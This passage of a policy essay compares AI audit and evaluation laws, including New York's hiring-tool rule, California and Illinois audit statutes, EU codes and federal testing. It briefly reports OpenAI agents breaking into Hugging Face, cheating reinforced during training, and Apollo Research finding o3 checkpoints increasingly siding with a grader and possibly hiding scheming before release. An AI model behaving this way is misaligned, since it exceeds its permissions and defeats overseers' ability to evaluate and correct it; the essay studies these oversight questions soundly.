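DCWP agreed to carry out most of the recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency now has more money and staff and a new commissioner known for aggressive enforcement, and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, so more employers may soon decide that their tools need an audit.

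Scientific disagreement explains little of this record. The law's narrow scope and poor enforcement did more damage than its choice of measure. The formula is simple, and a better one would not have redirected the hotline calls.

### Why more research could not have chosen the measure

During the rule-making, a commenter in NYC DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* objected that the audit treats any difference in scores between groups as bias. An auditor could instead look at the tool's mistakes. Precision is the share of accepted applicants who are qualified. The miss rate is the share of qualified applicants whom the tool rejects, and the false-positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants whom it accepts. When men and women have different base rates, meaning different shares of qualified applicants, it is usually impossible for all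 three measures to be the same for both groups, though wanting this seems fair.

Take the same 100 men and 100 women, of whom 60 men and 40 women are qualified, and a tool that makes some mistakes.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants accepted | 45 of 60 | 30 of 40 |
| Unqualified applicants accepted | 15 of 40 | 10 of 60 |
| Miss rate | 25% | 25% |
| Precision | 45/60 = 75% | 30/40 = 75% |
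| False-positive rate | 37.5% | 16.7% |

The tool has equal precision and equal miss rates, yet an unqualified man is more than twice as likely as an unqualified woman to get through. This follows from the definitions. If a share *p* of a group is qualified, the miss rate is *m* and the precision is *v*, then

false-positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*).

When *m* and *v* are the same for both groups, only *p* can differ, so the group with more qualified applicants must have the higher false-positive rate. This does not hold if the tool accepts no unqualified applicants or accepts no qualified ones.

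A designer could make the false-positive rates equal by accepting 10 unqualified men and 15 unqualified women, which is 25% of each. The miss rates stay the same, but precision is now 82% for men and 67% for women. An employer would find that recommended women were qualified less often than recommended men, which might encourage prejudice against women. The impact ratio also rises from 0.67 to 0.82, so only the second tool satisfies the four-fifths rule, although both tools reject a quarter of the qualified applicants in each group.

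Researchers can still make the choice easier. They can build a more accurate tool, which would make fewer mistakes and leave less unfairness to distribute. They can also check whether "qualified" is a fair label. If the requirements undervalued women's experience and 60 of the women could do the job, the base rates would be equal and the conflict would disappear. If the base rates do differ, somebody still has to decide which kind of fairness matters most.

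The impact ratio has the practical advantage that auditors need to know only who applied and who got through, whereas miss rates require knowing how well the rejected applicants would have done the job. It is therefore a defensible choice for a city that wanted a measure quickly, as long as nobody takes a ratio of 1 as proof of fairness.

### How the three approaches compare

| | Compute thresholds | Chinese pass rates | New York's impact ratio |
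|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | EU duties began a year after the AI Act took effect | 21 months from the 2024 document until the standard took effect | 19 months from enactment until the rule took effect |
| Clarity | One number, but disputes over how to count | Exact rates, but broad definitions of harm | An exact formula, but doubt about which tools it covers |
| Easy ways to game it | Train a smaller model and use more inference | Write easy questions, or train on the test | Give another factor slightly more weight than the tool |
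| Revision | The Commission can amend the EU's number, but California's needs a new law | Monthly for questions, but a new standard for the rates | DCWP can amend the rule after public comment |

All three began applying much sooner than the EU's duties for high-risk systems, which will begin 40 months after the AI Act took effect. But New York's rule shows that a law can start on time and still change very little. The compute thresholds are the hardest to defend as measures of safety, though they are probably the easiest to defend as rules, because they are used only to determine which models face extra duties.

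The power to revise a number also does little good if no one is required to use it. NYC DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) records two drafts and two public hearings in the months before the final version, so an agency can reconsider a measure fairly quickly when it has a reason to. The Commission has had the power to change its threshold since the AI Act took effect but has not done so. Frequent changes would make planning harder for developers, who need to know their duties before starting a training run that may take months. A fixed review date would limit this problem, especially if each new threshold applied only to models whose training had not yet begun.

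## Laws that leave the test method open

A legislature can require companies to assess their AI systems now and leave the test method to be settled later, so that it neither waits for a standard nor writes a number into the law. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, includes a 2024 passage in which Anthropic gave a good reason for this. The company expected outside testing to become a legal requirement eventually, but thought nobody yet knew which standards would work, and that "the way to learn that is to prototype such a regime". Evaluators who had to assess real products would find out which tests fail, and could replace them without waiting for a new law.

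Several recent laws and codes leave the method open in this way, but they give the choice to different people.

| Measure | Who decides what counts as safe | Who chooses the test | Who checks | When it begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The Code names the main risks, and each developer sets an acceptable level | The developer | The European Commission, with some outside evaluation | August 2025, with enforcement a year later |
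| California SB 53 | The law defines catastrophic risk, and each developer sets its own thresholds | The developer | The state attorney general | January 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The law and the developer's own safety framework | The developer | An independent auditor, every year | Audits from January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Each verification organisation | The same organisation | A state agency, which approves the organisation but not the model | Approval criteria due by January 2028 |
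| California AB 1405 | Whichever state law the audit concerns | The auditor | A state agency, which can investigate auditors | January 2029 |
| US federal framework | Unpublished | The federal government | The federal government | Ordered in June 2026 |

### Developers that choose their own tests

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet the AI Act's extra duties for models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, and companies may rely on the code until a harmonised standard exists. Signatories must consider at least four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They decide how much risk is acceptable and must justify that decision. They also choose their own evaluations, which should be state of the art.

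The Code also requires signatories to give qualified independent evaluators enough access, information and time, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. But a signatory that searches early and finds no qualified evaluator may go ahead without one, so a shortage of evaluators weakens this duty.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53*, which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess such risks. The attorney general can seek a fine from a company that breaks its own framework, but the law doesn't specify what a good framework would contain. An earlier version of the bill would have required large developers to undergo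 an independent audit every year and send the results to the attorney general. Legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill, and did the same with several other AI bills.

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, largely copies California's law but adds an audit requirement. From 1 January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission an outside audit every year. Auditors may see all the materials they reasonably need, and must describe their methods, their conflicts of interest and any important way the developer did not comply with the law. State officials can read the full report, and the developer must publish a summary.

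An Illinois audit mainly checks whether a company did what it promised. Suppose a developer's framework promises extra safeguards for any model that scores above 40% on a virology exam. The auditor can find out whether the company ran the exam, reported the score honestly and added the safeguards, but does not have to decide whether the exam predicts what a beginner could do in a laboratory. The 2025 trial with 153 beginners put that in doubt. A company could therefore pass its audit with a poor test, but it would have more trouble if it skipped a test it had promised. Outsiders could hardly detect that failure before these audits.

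### Evaluators that choose the tests

California took a different approach in two laws that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. SB 813 concerns "independent verification organizations", outside evaluators with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the Government Operations Agency to publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for approving these organizations. The state leaves the choice of test to the applicants. Each proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the agency then considers whether the applicant is competent and independent.

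No developer has to hire one of these organisations. The state also says that publishing its criteria does not endorse any AI system. Virginia acted before California did, with its governor approving a framework for such organisations in April, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026).

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who sells audits of companies' compliance with California's AI laws to join a public register. Two provisions in the bill's text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), should appeal to researchers who worry about validity. Auditors must explain the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate, reliable or valid, and the state will publish the explanation, except for trade secrets. In each report, they must also list what they did not assess and what evidence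 or access they lacked.

Registered auditors have to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". That clause lets the law take effect before the standards exist, and auditors will have to do more as better standards appear. The clause's weakness is that auditors can use almost any method in the meantime.

In the last weeks of SB 813, legislators replaced an outcome rule with a process rule. Until August 2026, the bill would have created a seven-member state commission to write two levels of standards, one for minimum compliance and one for companies that wanted to show they did much more. The second would have had to include criteria for assessing foreseeable risks and whether the remaining risk was appropriate. On 24 August, legislators dropped the commission and both standards. Two days later, they changed the definition of an audit from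 a check on whether a system met minimum requirements for safety, reliability or security to a check on a company's "internal controls, processes, or systems".

### Why 2028?

One might assume that legislators chose 2028 to give evaluation methods time to mature. California's legislative records offer little support for this.

AB 1405 would originally have required the state to start registering auditors by January 2027. The bill spent about thirteen months in the Senate committee that reviews spending, and on 25 August 2026 legislators moved the date to January 2029. The old date was by then only four months away, so some delay was unavoidable. The analyses that CalMatters reproduces give no reason for the new date. They report that the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, mostly for building a website, hiring staff and handling complaints.

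CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows a similar record for the other bill. The commission was due by July 2027, with no deadline for its standards. A committee estimated that the commission would probably cost tens of millions of dollars and noted that it would belong to an agency in its first year. California's technology department complained that the commission's work would overlap with its own duties under SB 53. Any of these could explain why legislators gave a smaller job to a different agency with a date six months later, but the analyses do not give a reason.

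The closest thing to a stated purpose is a comment in the AB 1405 analysis that the register would help California identify reliable auditors in case a future law required audits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had also concluded that the main obstacle to compulsory audits was the lack of rules about who may conduct them, to what standards and with what independence. Legislators apparently wanted a profession of AI auditors to exist before they required audits, and better test methods are only part of establishing one. MINT Research gives no reason for the Illinois date, so that date is also poor evidence of a plan to wait for the science to advance.

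Illinois's first compulsory audits can begin on the day California's approval criteria are due, and a year before California starts registering auditors, so Illinois auditors will probably have to work out their methods without much help from California. California could then learn from their first reports.

### Federal testing with unpublished criteria

In 2026, the federal government began testing models before release without telling the public what it tests for. In June, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not require licensing. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.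 Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result licensing in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

A company that signs the EU's Code can choose a bad test, but it must defend that choice to the Commission. Under the federal arrangement, where the tests are secret, a company may not know what result would lead the government to object, and outside researchers cannot say whether the tests measure anything useful. Officials have a good reason to hide the questions, because developers could train their models to answer them. But that does not justify hiding the criteria, since an examination board can publish its syllabus while keeping its questions secret.

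In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that is closer to the Illinois model. A federal centre would license verification organisations, and large developers would have to hire one to check their compliance twice a year. OpenAI would also prefer a federal requirement for independent assessments, though it called California's laws a step in the right direction, according to CIO Dive.

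### How thorough is an audit?

Two audits can both be "independent" and give very different amounts of assurance. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by 48 authors including Miles Brundage, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show the difference. Brundage previously led policy research at OpenAI and now heads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI).

The levels range from examining particular systems for a limited time to checking a company continuously, with methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors. At the levels in between, auditors need progressively deeper access and have to take less on trust. METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic presumably belongs towards the lower end, because it was a single study and depended on the company's own data.

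The levels describe how much confidence an audit deserves, so an audit at a high level might still find that a model is dangerous. Illinois could use the levels to specify how deep its audits must go. That would be more precise than the current instruction to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", since few generally accepted standards exist for auditing AI systems.

NIST has started to fill part of this gap with a draft guide, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, published in January 2026. It covers how to choose a benchmark that suits the purpose, how to run it, and how to analyse and report the results. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's study, a change of scorer changed the result, and good reporting would let outsiders notice when this happens. The guide is voluntary and sets no pass levels. It covers only automated benchmarks, so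 evaluators measuring uplift with human participants would need other guidance. The guide could still influence practice in California, where AB 1405 will require auditors to list the standards they use and mentions NIST's as an example.

### Does this let evaluators define safety?

Critics object that laws that leave the test method open let private organisations make a public decision. When a verification organisation picks a benchmark, it also picks a definition of harm. Khan and Hadfield-Menell's scorers disagreed widely about the same answers, so two organisations could apply to California with scorers that give very different results, and the agency could reasonably find both organisations competent.

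Developers would then have a reason to hire the more lenient one. SB 813 bars an organisation from accepting payment that depends on its findings, but the company under assessment may still choose and pay it, and an organisation that fails its clients may not keep them. Suppose each evaluator has a 70% chance of failing a certain model. If the developer can hire three and publish only the best result, and their verdicts are independent, the chance of at least one pass is

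1 − 0.7³ = 66%.

A Senate committee warned in 2025 that competition among private certifiers could drive down their standards. The danger was greater then because the original SB 813 protected the makers and users of a certified system from lawsuits over injury and property damage unless they had acted intentionally. In the committee's example, a company noticed serious safety problems in its certified self-driving software, used it anyway and killed a pedestrian, whose family could not sue. Legislators weakened this protection and later removed it. Under the final law, an audit that follows an identified standard is relevant evidence in court but does not settle the case, so a lax definition of safety will do less damage.

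The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, still objects that the law does not define these "identified standards" and that voluntary audits could become expected of every company. The first complaint is fair, and the agency could resolve it by publishing a list of them.

#### Are there enough evaluators?

Industry groups told California's legislators that the AI auditing industry was "virtually non-existent". Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, estimated in 2025 that only a handful of organisations, including itself, could qualify as certifiers under the original bill.

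The shortage may be less serious for the largest developers than this suggests. METR's study of Anthropic took roughly 28 person-weeks. If Illinois's law covered ten developers, and each audit took four times as much work, the audits would take about 1,100 person-weeks a year, or the work of about 24 people. Finding that many people who understand biology, computer security and machine learning, and who do not already work for a developer, is hard but seems possible by 2028.

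Auditing every hiring tool and chatbot would be harder, because many more companies make or use them. The Business Software Alliance has a stronger case here when it says that the field lacks the resources and that legislators should not assume an outside audit suits every kind of system.

#### Do evaluators depend on developers?

The most prominent recent investigation shows how much even a respected evaluator can depend on the company it is investigating. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, METR sent three investigators to OpenAI's offices for six days. They used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct how the agents had communicated. METR and OpenAI agreed that the investigation would not cover how the behaviour had arisen during training, although OpenAI itself reported that cheating had increased during one training run and that training had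 then reinforced it.

OpenAI also provided about $400,000 worth of free access to its models for the work, according to the California Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. The model that METR used belonged to the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. OpenAI could have refused the access or the credits, and an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has some reason to be tactful, though none of this shows that METR's findings were wrong.

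Evaluators can reduce this dependence without ending it. AVERI refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives but accepts free credits from six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Credits are probably less corrupting than cash, since nobody can pay salaries with them. Brundage has suggested funding audits from a common industry pool, or having companies pay for an audit without choosing the auditor. The second idea would also prevent the shopping around in the example above.

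AB 1405 also has independence rules. Auditors may not assess their own work, or take part in an audit if they had an important role at the company in the matter under audit within the past year. An earlier version also banned auditors from joining the company for a year after the audit. The final law only forbids them to seek or accept a job there during the audit, so an auditor could join the company as soon as the audit ends.

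The laws differ most on access. Illinois gives auditors a right to the materials they need, while SB 813 gives verification organisations no right to see anything. A developer that dislikes an organisation's questions can hire a different one or choose not to hire one at all.

#### When access does not become evidence

Brookings' warning that access is not evidence applies even to well-designed evaluations. In the summer of 2026, AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without Google seeing the questions or AVERI seeing the model's weights. Evaluators normally have to send their questions through the developer's systems, where the developer could keep them and train on them.

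Google and AVERI first approved the code that would run the test. Google then put the encrypted model into a protected part of a computer that neither side could look inside, and AVERI added its encrypted questions. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. The technique added less than 5% to the computing cost, and most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review.

In the pilot, Google kept some of its code hidden, and Google's own services helped verify that the protected computer was working as promised. The model was small enough to fit on a single chip. More importantly for the public, AVERI sent its findings to Google in confidence, and nobody published a safety score. The pilot was meant to show that the method could work, and it did. But a law that required only this kind of access could still leave outsiders without knowing whether the model had passed.

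Testing only the finished model also limits what evaluators can learn. Apollo Research argues that a model may show signs of scheming partway through training and then learn to hide them before release, which would be a more serious form of evaluation awareness. Apollo studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. It first taught them that their grader and developer wanted different things. In one scenario about breaking a promise, an earlier version sided with the grader 40% of the time and a late one did so 87% of the time. Apollo therefore wants outsiders to examine intermediate versions, the training data and how the developer responded to warning signs.

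### The supporters' reply

Supporters of open-ended laws can use Apollo's proposal as an example. If a statute prescribed a test of the finished model, legislators would have to amend it before auditors could look at earlier versions. An Illinois auditor may already be able to ask for them, at least if the developer's framework promised to look for such behaviour. The Alliance for Secure AI similarly told California's legislators that technical requirements in a statute may be obsolete before they take effect. The UK institute's hardest cyber test supports this argument, since it went from unbeaten to routinely beaten within months.

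Supporters can also point out that developers already define safety, so even an imperfect outside evaluator adds a second opinion. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, recommended in 2024 that evaluators "show their work" wherever they cannot yet rely on agreed standards, so that others can assess the evaluators. AB 1405 requires part of this, because anyone will be able to read how registered auditors justify their methods.

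Fathom goes further and predicts a race to the top, in which companies seek approval from strict evaluators because customers value it. That could happen only if customers can tell a strict evaluator from a lenient one, and the final SB 813 will not help them much. Its first version would have required certifiers to report the combined results of their assessments to the legislature every year. The law that passed instead requires summaries of their methods, along with changes in their funding, governance and application details. Legislators will learn which tests evaluators use but not how often models fail them. Without failure rates, it is hard to tell which tests are too easy. The first reports can come no sooner than a year after the state approves an organisation, which probably means 2029.

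This weakens the argument that methods will improve once a law requires assessment. Improving them requires a record of results that people can compare, and of the laws discussed here, only Illinois's requires both regular outside audits and a public summary of the findings. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told CIO Dive that California's laws were a first step towards a system with more compulsory audits, but that audits work best against a defined set of expectations.

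A legislature could supply those expectations and still leave the test method open. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, supported SB 813 because it thought the state would set outcomes, such as safety and privacy, and independent experts would work out how to verify them. This would leave the choice of values to public officials and the technical choices to people who can revise them quickly. That was a fair description of the bill in July 2026, but legislators removed the state's standards in August.
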